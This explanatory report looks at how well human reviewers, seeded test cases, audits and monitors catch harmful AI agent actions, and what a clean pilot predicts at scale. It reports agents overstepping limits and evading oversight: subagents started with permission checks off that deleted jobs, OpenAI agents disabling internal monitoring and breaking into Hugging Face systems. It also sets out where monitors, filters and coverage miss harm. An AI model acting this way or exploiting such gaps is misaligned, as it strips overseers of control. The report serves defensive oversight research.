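
| Role | What the person sees | Time available | What the person can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| User who approves prompts | One proposed command, in the middle of other work | Usually seconds | Allow or refuse that command |
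| Trained reviewer | A flagged case, with the transcript and often a model's summary | Ten minutes in the invented pilot | Dismiss the case, confirm it or pass it on |
| Incident responder | Logs from the agent and the systems it touched | Under OpenAI's procedure, 30 minutes to show that a serious alarm is false | Pause the activity, reverse its effects and search for related actions |

Users know what they asked for, which auto mode's monitor most often misjudges, but they give each decision the least attention. Reviewers have more time but must work out the user's wishes from the transcript. Responders see few cases, and the harm may already be under way by the time they see one.

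### Users who approve every prompt

In a study published in August 2026, Anthropic tested whether users would catch a dangerous command in a permission prompt. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not what it measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did not run anything dangerous.

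The testers blocked the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The published figures give this breakdown:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers did little to make up for auto mode's mistakes. They stopped only six of the 116 commands it allowed, or about 5%, compared with 15% of those it blocked. Requiring approval from both auto mode and the testers would have stopped 943 commands, instead of the 937 that auto mode blocked alone.

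People also blocked a smaller share of the dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early on to only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Habit is the obvious explanation, although the testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose, and some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. Developers protecting their own code might be more careful. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more alert.

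Anthropic was also assessing its own product, and the test commands were all clearly dangerous, so a monitor with written block rules should do well on them. The announcement doesn't report false block rates for either side, and a monitor that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Auto mode's 0.4% false positive rate in March makes it unlikely that overblocking explains its score. These weaknesses could change the size of the gap, but they probably don't account for all 75 percentage points.

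In ordinary use, users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many click without reading, but if nearly all commands are harmless, a careful user would approve nearly all of them too. The approval rate is worrying only when combined with the study's finding that people also approve most dangerous commands.

Users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work. A plan gives the user something worth reading when changing course is still easy. Many rejections probably reflect a preference for another approach, so the figure shows that people engage with plans but doesn't measure how often they catch harmful ones.

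Many users skip some or all permission prompts. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions start in the mode that skips permission checks. By June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt.

The company also compared real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had requested the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and may have used each for different work. The comparison also excludes sessions that the safety systems did not flag.

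Operators should therefore not count routine user approval as a strong safeguard. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. That advice makes sense if these reviews are occasional and deliberate, and don't come after dozens of other approval prompts.

### Rare targets

The testers' 13.6% is a poor estimate of trained reviewers' accuracy, because trained reviewers see selected cases and spend minutes on each. If trained reviewers did perform that badly, reviewing an average flag in the pilot would be worth $15 only when the possible loss exceeded about $2,800, instead of about $470. Radiologists and airport screeners are a closer comparison, because they are also trained to look for something rare.

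Psychologists have found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which they call the low-prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues first studied it by asking people to search artificial baggage images. When the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

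Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, found a similar effect in a working hospital. Over nine months, they inserted 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of 14 radiologists. This raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. When six of them later read all 100 cases in a laboratory, where half the cases showed cancer, they missed 12% of the cancers.

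The hospital readers had missed 15 cancers. In the laboratory, all six readers found seven of these, and at least one reader found each of the other eight, so the signs were visible. The laboratory readers also knew they were in a study, so the number of cancers was not the only difference between the settings. But Evans and colleagues would have expected readers to be more motivated in the clinic, where the patients seemed real, which should have reduced misses there.

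People miss rare targets partly because they want stronger evidence before reporting something they seldom see, and partly because their attention drifts. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people searching for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. They attributed most misses of the rare targets to wandering attention.

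*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that a screening image stays in view until the reader moves on, unlike the brief signals in older studies of attention. A transcript also stays in view, so the reviewer decides when to stop looking. But a harmful action doesn't have a distinctive appearance. A deletion may look ordinary unless the reviewer notices that the user asked the agent, 50 lines earlier, to keep the folder. Reviewers will probably miss a larger share of harmful actions when harm is rare, but the 12% and 30% miss rates may not apply to them.

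Filtering by the monitor should help reviewers, because it makes harmful actions less rare in their queue. In the invented pilot, 0.02% of all checked actions are harmful, compared with 4% of flagged actions and 12% of high-scoring ones. Harmful actions are even rarer among unflagged actions, so reviewers who sample those might well overlook one.

The average can also hide poor detection of much rarer kinds of harm. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a phone game in which players search luggage for banned items. Players found 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. These results come from millions of trials in Mitroff and Biggs's *The ultra-rare-item effect*. The players were not professional screeners, and some of the rare items may have been harder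 to see.

In the pilot, a type of harm that reached the queue once every three weeks would make up about 0.08% of flags. A reviewer could become very good at confirming mass deletions and still miss an unusual data leak.

### Test cases in the queue

Adding known harmful cases to the queue makes harm less rare for the reviewer and shows how much the reviewer misses. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* by having students search for letters. In one experiment, 81 students looked for a T or an O, each of which appeared in 10% of the ordinary displays. The researchers then mixed in 50 extra displays with known targets, 80% of them showing the same letter.

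Detection of the more common test letter rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. Detection of the other test letter rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could easily be chance. In another experiment, detection did not improve for a letter that never appeared in the test displays. Eye tracking suggested that these differences arose because the test displays drew people's attention towards features of the more common test letter. Students who were told after each test display where the target had been also seemed to improve somewhat at detecting the less common letter.

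Test cases in a pilot should cover many kinds of harm, especially those that reviewers seldom see. If the test cases contain only database deletions, they may do nothing to help reviewers detect leaks. Reviewers should also learn promptly which test cases they missed.

Airports have used a similar method for years. *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, describes a system that adds images of guns, explosives and other threats to X-rays of real bags. Screeners who identify too few of these images in a month must take extra training. The method has had several problems that a pilot deployment could easily repeat.

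Planted test cases can look unrealistic. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 screeners at a European airport to rate 600 X-ray images with artificially inserted threats. After adjusting for sampling, they found that 34% looked wrong or showed an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for threats placed among loose items in a tray and 8% for those placed in a bag. If test transcripts have a recognisable style, perhaps because an older model wrote them, reviewers may learn to spot the style instead of the harm.

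Tests of reviewers also need to stay secret. US airports tested screeners by having people try to carry prohibited items past them. When an outside contractor repeated these tests at 40 airports, screeners did worse than in the tests run by local staff. Officials suspected that some local tests had not stayed secret, and several airports had trouble finding testers whom screeners would not recognise. GAO also found that almost 14% of airports had submitted no results from the inserted images in one year. A pilot deployment should therefore have someone outside the review team prepare the test cases, and should treat missing results as a fault to investigate.

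A system can fail even when its reviewers score well on inserted cases. At the airport that Riz à Porta and colleagues studied, screeners caught 88% of the inserted images. But the trade publication IFSEC Global reported that undercover officers got mock weapons through US checkpoints more than 70% of the time, and 95% of the time two years earlier. The tests took place in different countries, and the undercover tests could also expose weaknesses in equipment and procedures that inserted images do not check.

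If the pilot replaced eight of its 150 weekly reviews with test cases, dropping only lower-scoring flags, reviewers would see about one fewer real harmful action every nine weeks. The 64 test cases over the pilot would measure an 80% catch rate to within about ten percentage points. That is precise enough to reveal a team that misses half of the harmful actions it reviews, but not to compare individual reviewers or kinds of harm.

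Test cases must not set off a real emergency response. In the hospital study, the system identified a case as a test only when a radiologist tried to file a final abnormal report. A review system could likewise identify a test case when a reviewer tries to pass it to the incident team.

### Fewer and richer cases

Hospitals have long experience with people dismissing computer warnings, such as prescribing systems' alerts about allergies and dangerous drug combinations. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies and found that clinicians overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts. Expert reviewers judged between 29.4% and 100% of those overrides appropriate.

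The override rate is a poor measure of how careful people are. In one study, clinicians overrode 83% of drug-allergy alerts for hospital inpatients, and 96.5% of those overrides were appropriate. In another, they overrode 78% of alerts about doses for patients with kidney problems, but only 29% of those overrides were appropriate, so they wrongly dismissed about 55% of all the kidney alerts. An operator that wants to know whether reviewers dismiss flags too easily needs someone to reread a sample of dismissed flags for each kind of action.

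In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) looked for the causes of alert fatigue in three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder about recommended care for each additional reminder they received per visit. They were also 10% less likely to accept one for each increase of five percentage points in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. The number of visits they handled made no clear difference.

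These are associations, so the extra reminders may not have caused all of the decline. Clinicians with sicker patients got more reminders and may have had better reasons to postpone them, although the researchers adjusted for patients' other illnesses. The researchers also found that responses to newly introduced reminders did not steadily decline over the following months, which suggests that removing repeated warnings would help more than replacing old warnings with new ones.

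This is another reason for the pilot to combine related flags into one case. If the 417 weekly flags came in groups of four from the same piece of work, reviewers would have about 104 cases and could spend 14 minutes on every one in the 25 hours available. A grouped case can also show what the user asked for, what the agent tried and how it responded to each block, so reviewing it is closer to judging a plan than to approving a single command. Grouping can hide a serious action among several trivial ones, so each case should open with the action that could do the most damage.

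### Original records beside the summary

A model's summary makes a long case readable, but it may omit a crucial detail. In tests by Yang and colleagues, a neutral summary sometimes hid what was wrong with a payment. So the reviewer needs the original transcript next to the summary, with each statement in the summary linked to the transcript lines that support it. The reviewer can also use the transcript to answer questions that auto mode's monitor cannot, such as where the agent got the ID of job "abc123".

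*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys what people need to investigate an AI agent that trades on financial markets. It ranks the agent's own explanation as the weakest evidence, below logs of its orders and tool calls, and treats outside records as a separate check. In one invented example, an agent reports buying 3,000 shares, but the broker's statement shows 2,800. A reviewer who read only the agent's explanation, however closely, would miss the difference.

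Besides the transcript, useful records for an incident responder include what information the agent had and when it arrived, which model version was running, what the agent had stored in memory, and who approved or overrode each step. Ren and colleagues found no study of trading agents that recorded everything needed to reconstruct a single decision. An operator can find gaps in its records before an incident by choosing an ordinary action and asking someone outside the project to reconstruct it from the records alone.

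On one benchmark of failed runs by teams of agents, the best automated method identified the responsible agent 53.5% of the time but the decisive step only 14.2% of the time. A responder could use a tool that accurate to choose where to start reading, but couldn't rely on it to decide when they had read enough.

Busy reviewers may not open the records they are given. The operator can check whether they do by including a few test cases whose summary sounds harmless but whose transcript shows a problem.

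### Second readers and the power to stop

Breast-screening services deal with missed cancers partly by having more than one person read each image. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes the system in the Australian state of Victoria, where two radiologists read every mammogram and a third settles disagreements. It compares this system with a single reader whose workload includes many known targets, using artificial images and volunteers without medical training. In the more realistic experiment, the known targets led people to find more real ones but also to raise more false alarms, and did not clearly improve their ability to tell targets from non-targets. Known targets are therefore not a proven substitute for a second reader.

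Suppose each reviewer in the pilot stops 80% of harmful cases and wrongly stops 5% of harmless ones. If their errors are independent, the way they combine their decisions makes a large difference:

| Arrangement | Harmful cases stopped | Harmless cases stopped |
|---|---:|---:|
| One reviewer | 80% | 5% |
| Two reviewers, either can stop the case | 96% | 9.8% |
| Two reviewers, a third settles disagreements | 90% | 0.7% |

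Real reviewers would gain less, because they tend to miss the same things. *Errors in visual search* suggests that people miss clearly visible targets almost at random, so a second reader should catch many of those. People are more likely to miss hard-to-see targets consistently. In a transcript, a second reader might notice a command that the first skipped over, but both might fail to understand an unfamiliar database. In such cases, the second reader should have different expertise and reach a verdict before seeing the first reader's.

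Having a second reviewer read the 20 most severe cases each week would use 20 of the pilot's 150 reviews. If the agent is still running, either reviewer should be able to pause it, and a third should decide whether it can continue. The operator then gets the higher catch rate while the agent can still do harm, and most false alarms cause only a short delay.

The reviewer needs the authority to order that pause without asking a manager, because waiting for permission adds to a delay that may already include most of an hour in the queue. The pause should cover the whole session and any subagents, since an agent that is refused one command can try another. It should also preserve the records for the incident team.

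The rarity of real incidents also discourages people from acting on a suspicion. Evans and colleagues note that caution about reporting something very rare is usually wise but can do harm in screening. If $10,000 is at stake and a wrong stop costs $100, pausing the agent is worthwhile once the chance of harm exceeds about 1%, but few people would want to wake their manager over a chance that small.

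## Measuring what the whole system misses

Developers usually publish recall for the monitor alone. Operators also need to know how many harmful actions human reviewers recognise, which depends on every step from the agent's action to the reviewer's verdict.

### The detection chain

People recognise a harmful action only if it reaches a monitor, the monitor flags it, later filters keep the flag and a reviewer judges it correctly. Suppose that in the invented pilot, 95% of harmful actions reach the monitor, which flags 83% of them. Later filters keep 90% of the harmful actions it flags, and reviewers recognise 80% of those they receive. The overall rate is the product:

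0.95 × 0.83 × 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.57

The pilot's monitor checks 20 harmful actions a week, so at 95% coverage the agent must take about 21. Reviewers recognise about 12:

| Step | Harmful actions remaining | Lost at this step |
|---|---:|---:|
| Agent acts | 21.1 | |
| Action reaches the monitor | 20.0 | 1.1 |
| Monitor flags it | 16.6 | 3.4 |
| Filters keep the flag | 14.9 | 1.7 |
| Reviewer recognises the harm | 12.0 | 3.0 |

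A perfect monitor would raise the overall rate to 68%, and perfect reviewers would raise it to 71%. If the company reviews only its 150 top-ranked flags, however, about 77% of the harmful flagged actions reach a person instead of 90%, and the overall rate falls to 48%.

Multiplying the catch rates of successive steps is valid only if each rate is measured on the cases that the previous step passed on. Suppose 80% of harmful actions are blatant and 20% are subtle, and that the monitor, the filters and the reviewers each catch every blatant case and no subtle one. Each would score 80% in a separate test on all harmful actions, and the product would be 51%. But the whole system would catch 80%, because the monitor would pass on every blatant case and the later steps would miss none of them.

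The estimate can also overstate how much the chain catches. If a monitor covers 95% of an agent's actions but half of the harmful ones fall in the other 5%, the chain catches only 30% of the harmful actions. Similarly, at Anthropic, the cybersecurity incidents all occurred in traffic it sampled at a rate of 0.2%.

When a monitor samples actions and reads what led up to each one, coverage also depends on how long the session continues after the harmful action. If n is the number of actions from the harmful one to the end of the session, and the system samples each action independently at rate s, the chance that at least one sample includes the harmful action is:

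1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

At a 25% sampling rate, the chance of sampling the harmful action or at least one later action is 25% if the harmful action is the agent's last and 94% if nine more follow. At a 0.2% rate, the chance is 18% even if 99 more follow.

A chain that recognises 57% of harmful actions is weak protection against any single one, but it may be enough to reveal that an agent has a problem. If misses were independent, the chance of recognising at least one of three harmful actions would be 92%. Anthropic similarly argued in April that an agent that attempted serious harm once would probably try again, so Anthropic's monitoring would probably produce evidence. The argument is much weaker if all the attempts are of a kind that the monitoring tends to miss.

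A correct verdict can also come too late. If a quarter of the pilot's 12 weekly findings come after the damage can no longer be repaired, the system detects 57% of harmful actions but only 43% in time. The time available might be seconds for a leaked password and weeks for a bug in unreleased code.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI publish

GovAI concluded in 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI have not published enough information for outsiders to judge how well either company's after-the-fact monitoring works. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, but not how often those attacks pass the later filters and reach a person. OpenAI reports that its monitor flags every transcript that employees have independently flagged.

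GovAI points out that the OpenAI result means little if employees catch only obvious cases. Suppose 40 of 100 harmful sessions are obvious and 60 are subtle, and the monitor flags all the obvious ones and half of the subtle ones. If employees report 20 sessions, all obvious, the monitor has flagged everything they reported, although its recall is only 70%.

GovAI recommends that companies:

1. report what share of model outputs they monitor, for each type of deployment;
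2. report what share of synthetic attacks the system sends to human review;
3. report what share of those attacks the reviewers escalate;
4. report how long it takes to detect an attack;
5. make the synthetic attacks resemble the real attacks they stand in for.

An outsider could use the first three figures to estimate how well the whole chain performs. For the invented pilot, they would be 95%, 75% and 80%, as long as harmful actions were no more common in the unmonitored outputs than in the monitored ones.

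Anthropic's reports cover the early steps far better than the later ones. Its *Risk Report* (February 2026) gives coverage and recall for the monitor used on Claude Code inside the company. Anthropic had tested this monitor on four sets of harmful transcripts. A researcher read summaries of what remained after filtering, and about 20 full transcripts a week, but Anthropic had not tested the filter.

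In April, Anthropic ran a small test of that step by inserting five harmful transcripts from an internal exercise into a day's traffic. The filter forwarded four of them. It discarded 95% of what the monitor flagged, and Anthropic regularly changed it without measuring the effect on recall. The company did not run the same test on its other monitor's filter, and it had not evaluated how well its staff investigated the cases that reached them.

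The sampling rates that ai.rud.is lists from the August risk report are almost the same as April's. One monitor reads every output with extended reasoning from the most common agent tools. The other samples about half of the text from agent tools at some point, but only about 0.02% of some traffic. Anthropic widened its coverage later that month.

OpenAI's stated coverage is much higher. SecurityBrief reports that less than 0.1% of traffic is outside the company's monitoring, mainly in custom or local setups. That figure is for internal coding agents, so it does not show how much of OpenAI's training and testing a monitor covers.

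### Seeded test cases

An operator has three main ways to look for misses, and each leaves a different gap:

| Method | What the operator learns | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Seeded test cases | How often each step misses known kinds of harm | Kinds of harm that nobody thought to test |
| Random audits of unflagged actions | Roughly how much harm goes unflagged | Rare harm, unlogged activity and harm that reviewers fail to recognise |
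| Reports from users and outsiders | Failures anywhere, including outside the monitor's coverage | Harm without visible effects, and how common misses are |

Seeded cases are the only one of these methods in which the operator knows the right answer in advance. Most published tests stop at the monitor, but a seeded case can continue to a reviewer who does not know it is a test. If the pilot fed in 100 such cases, about 75 would reach a reviewer and take 12.5 hours to review. The operator could then estimate how often the steps after coverage catch such cases, to within about ten percentage points, without assuming anything about how the steps' errors are related. Recording where each case stopped would also show the operator which step to fix.

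To test coverage, the operator needs to run harmless, marked actions through the agent's ordinary tools, including in unusual local setups, and check that each one appears in the monitor's records. Inserting a transcript directly at the monitor cannot test coverage, because it skips the step where actions can fail to reach the monitor.

Test cases also tend to be easier than real ones. In April, Anthropic's current monitor flagged every synthetic transcript of dangerous or scheming behaviour, but only five of seven real internal transcripts that staff had selected for recklessness or security risk. Seven transcripts are too few to establish a gap, but one would expect real cases to be harder to catch, because real mistakes can look like ordinary work and people writing test cases can only include harm they recognise.

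Replaying past incidents avoids that problem. When Anthropic replayed the cybersecurity incidents in September, it found that auto mode would have blocked two of the three main ones. New after-the-fact monitors would have missed the most serious incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the model's environment was simulated. But an operator can replay only the incidents it has already found. Before these incidents, Anthropic had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of a simulation with signs of the real internet.

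An outside tester can supply cases that the developer did not think of. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into real coding transcripts to test auto mode, according to Anthropic. Apollo shared some of the successful attacks, and Anthropic strengthened the monitor, mainly by giving it more information about the systems it protects. Apollo then retested the monitor on attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. The monitor caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across the shared and held-out attacks together, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

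The held-out set matters most in this design because a developer can improve its score on attacks it has studied. The combined 7% includes attacks Anthropic had studied, so the rate on new attacks alone could be higher. Anthropic doesn't state how many attacks there were, or whether the stronger monitor raised more false alarms.

Anthropic warns that 7% is not the miss rate on real traffic, because Apollo built the attacks to find weaknesses and made them more malicious than anything the agent would do unprompted. The real rate is not necessarily lower, however. Auto mode missed 17% of real overeager actions in March, and overeager actions have no malice for a monitor to detect.

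### What a small test can establish

That 17% came from 52 actions, of which the monitor missed nine. Another 52 actions of the same kind could easily have produced six misses or 13. One standard way to express this uncertainty is the Wilson interval, which gives a range of true rates compatible with a result. For an observed rate p in n independent cases, the 95% interval is:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

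With p = 9/52 and n = 52, the interval runs from about 9% to 30%, so the pilot's monitor could be missing two to six of the 20 harmful actions it checks each week. If the other three steps perform as assumed, the whole chain could catch between 48% and 62% of harmful actions.

The same formula gives these ranges for some of the tests that Anthropic has published:

| Test | Missed | Compatible miss rates |
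|---|---:|---:|
| Auto mode, real overeager actions | 9 of 52 | 9% to 30% |
| February monitor, synthetic subtle attacks | about 17 of 187 | 6% to 14% |
| February monitor, attacks from outside researchers | 1 of 46 | 0.4% to 11% |
| February monitor, edited real transcripts | 0 of 5 | 0% to 43% |
| April monitor, real reckless or insecure sessions | 2 of 7 | 8% to 64% |
| April filter, transcripts from an internal exercise | 1 of 5 | 4% to 62% |

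The ranges are widest for the tests an operator most needs, those that used real material or covered more than the monitor. Cases for these tests take more work to collect, and halving the width of a range takes roughly four times as many.

These ranges account only for sampling error, not for differences between the test set and real use. Auto mode's 52 actions exclude any that went unnoticed, so the true miss rate for all overeager actions could be above the interval's upper bound of 30%.

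### Random audits and the rule of three

Random audits can find harmful actions that nobody thought to test for, because any logged action can be selected. But harmful actions are so rare that an audit will almost certainly find none.

Suppose reviewers check n randomly chosen unflagged actions and find nothing wrong. If a share p of all unflagged actions were harmful, the chance of such a clean result would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

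p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

If the pilot audits 400 unflagged actions and finds none harmful, the rate of harmful actions among unflagged ones could still be as high as 3/400, or 0.75%. With nearly 100,000 unflagged actions a week, the monitor could be missing up to about 750 harmful actions a week, although the true number in the example is about three. The audits would take 67 hours, almost as long as reviewing a full week of flags. If the company audited only 20 unflagged actions a week, it would have 160 audits by the end of the pilot, and the upper limit would be almost 1,900 missed actions a week.

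| Clean random audits | Reviewer hours | Missed harmful actions a week could be as high as |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 160 | 27 | 1,870 |
| 400 | 67 | 750 |
| 3,000 | 500 | 100 |
| 15,000 | 2,500 | 20 |

Finding one harmful action among the 400 would also give only a rough estimate of about 250 misses a week, with a 95% range from about six to nearly 1,400.

The rule also assumes that reviewers always recognise harm. If they catch only 80%, as in the pilot, 400 clean audits are equivalent to 320 by reviewers who miss nothing, and the limit rises from 750 to about 930. Reviewers may catch an even smaller share of harm in unflagged actions, where it is rarest.

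The audits must be independent too, so auditing 400 actions from a handful of sessions tells the operator much less than auditing 400 from separate sessions. The operator could audit whole sessions instead. If the pilot's weekly actions come from 500 sessions, 100 clean session audits would mean that no more than about 15 sessions a week contain unnoticed harm. That limit is more useful than one of 750 actions, but reviewers must be able to find a single bad step among 200.

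If a model does the audits, it should be a different model from the one the monitor runs on, because the same model would tend to miss the same things and make the system look better than it is.

Random audits alone would take too long to establish a low miss rate, so an operator has to get most of the evidence from seeded cases, which are all harmful.

### Reports from users and outsiders

Seeded tests and random audits miss failures that never enter the records they draw from. ai.rud.is describes one such failure from Anthropic's August report. An employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The company neither logged this employee's AI use nor covered it with automated after-the-fact monitoring. Old instructions led the agent to start subagents with permission checks turned off, and one subagent deleted a large number of jobs. People discovered the unmonitored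 agents only because the jobs disappeared. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

Reports like this can expose a gap the operator didn't know about, but only if somebody notices the damage and connects it to an agent. A mass deletion is hard to overlook, but a small error in a research result, or a file copied while the original stays in place, may never prompt a complaint. The operator also can't calculate a miss rate from reports, because it doesn't know how many similar failures went unreported.

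The main value of user reports is in showing the operator where to look next. If a user reports a harmful action, the operator can check whether the action never reached the monitor, the monitor failed to flag it, or a human reviewer dismissed the flag. Anthropic found failures of the last kind in its training process, where human reviewers dismissed some automated warnings about flawed training tasks as false positives. The flawed tasks stayed in use longer than they should have, and Anthropic is now tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag.

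### Failures of coverage and speed

Anthropic's search for cybersecurity incidents shows that even a large search can miss incidents if it leaves out some of the relevant transcripts. Anthropic had an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts from cybersecurity tests in which the company believed Claude could have reached the internet. The search found three incidents, which Anthropic disclosed in July. In August, while gathering transcripts for outside investigators, the company discovered another set of tests with internet access that the first search had left out. One of those tests contained a fourth incident, from January.

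The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs, many other evaluations and the logs of subagents. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, picked out 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. This search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

The search's reliability has to be judged from the four known incidents it had a chance to find. It found all four, which is compatible with a miss rate of up to 53%. All four came from tests built by the same company, so they probably resembled one another. The rule of three should not be applied to the 481 million transcripts, because nobody confirmed that they were clean. The initial scan would also have skipped any harm that did not involve the internet.

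The fourth incident went undiscovered for about seven months, until August. An average detection time calculated before then would have left it out, so averages based on known incidents make a system look faster than it is. An operator can avoid this by timing seeded cases, whose starting point it knows, and counting any still undetected at the end of the test as late. The pilot should also time the flags in its review queue and count any still unread at the end as late. In the earlier example, a new flag could wait 14 weeks, so an eight-week pilot would end before anyone had read it.

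Other records can reveal an incident that a transcript search misses. A follow-up letter to Anthropic, published by Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress, asked whether anyone had collected network logs from the test environments and who was responsible for reviewing them. These are sensible questions for any pilot, because unexpected outgoing traffic would show that a supposedly sealed environment was open, even if no monitor had read the transcripts.

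A monitoring failure is especially misleading when it also stops logging. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations between May 2025 and April 2026. According to ai.rud.is, the setting that turned off blocking also turned off the logging of flags, so conversations that should have been flagged never appeared in the review system. When Anthropic later checked the transcripts it had kept, it found no evidence of concerning misuse. These were conversations rather than agent sessions, but a monitor for agents could fail the same way, and reviewers would see no flags even if harm had occurred. Sending a harmless test case through every route each day would have exposed the gap almost at once.

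Coverage can also change after the operator measures it. *OpenAI agents disabled internal misbehavior monitoring system* (Rao, 2026) reports OpenAI's disclosure in October that its agents had disabled parts of the company's internal monitoring.

Outside assessors can check parts of the monitoring and escalation process that published figures leave out. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that they examine which flags reach reviewers, how the company handled past flags and whether reviewers acted in time to prevent harm. Such work can be expensive. After OpenAI's agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, METR and Redwood Research examined about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message board entries. Their visit grew from two planned days to six, and the AI-assisted analysis cost about $400,000. Findings can also become outdated quickly because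 companies keep changing their monitoring, so an operator should repeat its end-to-end tests whenever it changes a monitor, a filter or the tools its agents use.

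## What pilot data can predict about a larger deployment

Suppose none of the agent's 800,000 actions in the hypothetical eight-week pilot causes a severe incident, such as losing a customer database, and the company now wants to give the agent to a hundred times as many users. A small deployment can quickly reveal common failures, as OpenAI found with the long-running model whose use it paused, but it is weak evidence about rare ones.

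### The scale-up calculation

By the rule of three, severe incidents could still occur at a rate of 3/800,000, or 3.75 per million actions. A deployment 100 times larger would involve 80 million actions in eight weeks, so the company could face 300 severe incidents.

That figure assumes the company would have noticed any severe incident in the pilot. If its system detects only 83% of them, the limit rises to about 4.5 per million, or 360 incidents. At 57%, the rate for the whole detection chain in the earlier example, it rises to about 530. If the deployment is k times larger than the pilot and the system detects a share d of severe incidents, a clean pilot leaves room for:

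3 × k / d

These are upper limits, not forecasts, and the true number could be zero. But a clean pilot is also quite likely at rates that would cause trouble later:

| True rate per million actions | Chance of a clean pilot | Expected incidents in the larger deployment |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 3.75 | 5% | 300 |
| 1 | 45% | 80 |
| 0.1 | 92% | 8 |
| 0.0125 | 99% | 1 |

The company would need 240 million incident-free actions to be 95% confident that the expected number of incidents in the larger deployment is at most one. At the pilot's pace, that would take 46 years.

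### When actions are not independent

The rule of three assumes that actions are independent and equally likely to cause an incident, but actions within one session aren't independent. If the agent misunderstands the user's first message or reads a planted instruction, that can affect every later action in the session. The pilot's 800,000 actions came from 4,000 sessions of 200 actions each, so the evidence may be closer to 4,000 independent observations than to 800,000.

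Applied to sessions, the rule gives a limit of 3 in 4,000, which again comes to 300 in the larger deployment. But these are bad sessions, and each could contain several incidents. At five incidents per session, the total would be 1,500.

The same problem can arise among users. Suppose the pilot has 50 users, and the danger depends on how each user has set up their systems. The company then has only 50 observations, and almost 6% of users could have a dangerous set-up. In a deployment with 5,000 users, that would be about 290, any of whom could have repeated incidents.

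*Post-Audit Mirage* (2026) states similar conditions for the guarantee of a monitor that tracks harm rates in separate groups. The outcomes within each group must be independent and have the same fixed probability of harm. Even then, the guarantee does not cover a group the operator left out or a deployment where conditions have changed.

### Why the rate changes with scale

A wider release usually changes the mix of work. Suppose database actions cause ten severe incidents per million and all other actions cause 0.1. If database work makes up 5% of the pilot, the overall rate is about 0.6 per million, and the pilot has a 62% chance of having no severe incidents. With the same mix, the larger deployment would have about 48. If the new users are mostly engineers and database work rises to half of all actions, the larger deployment would have about 400, exceeding the limit of 300 even though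 neither kind of work has become more dangerous.

New users also word the same requests differently. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a model reword each of 309 harmful requests in 25 ways, without trying to trick the models being tested. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B was about one in eight million, but it was 28% for the rewording most likely to get one. This is an extreme case from a small chat model, but it shows why the wording used by a few dozen pilot users is a poor sample of everyone else's.

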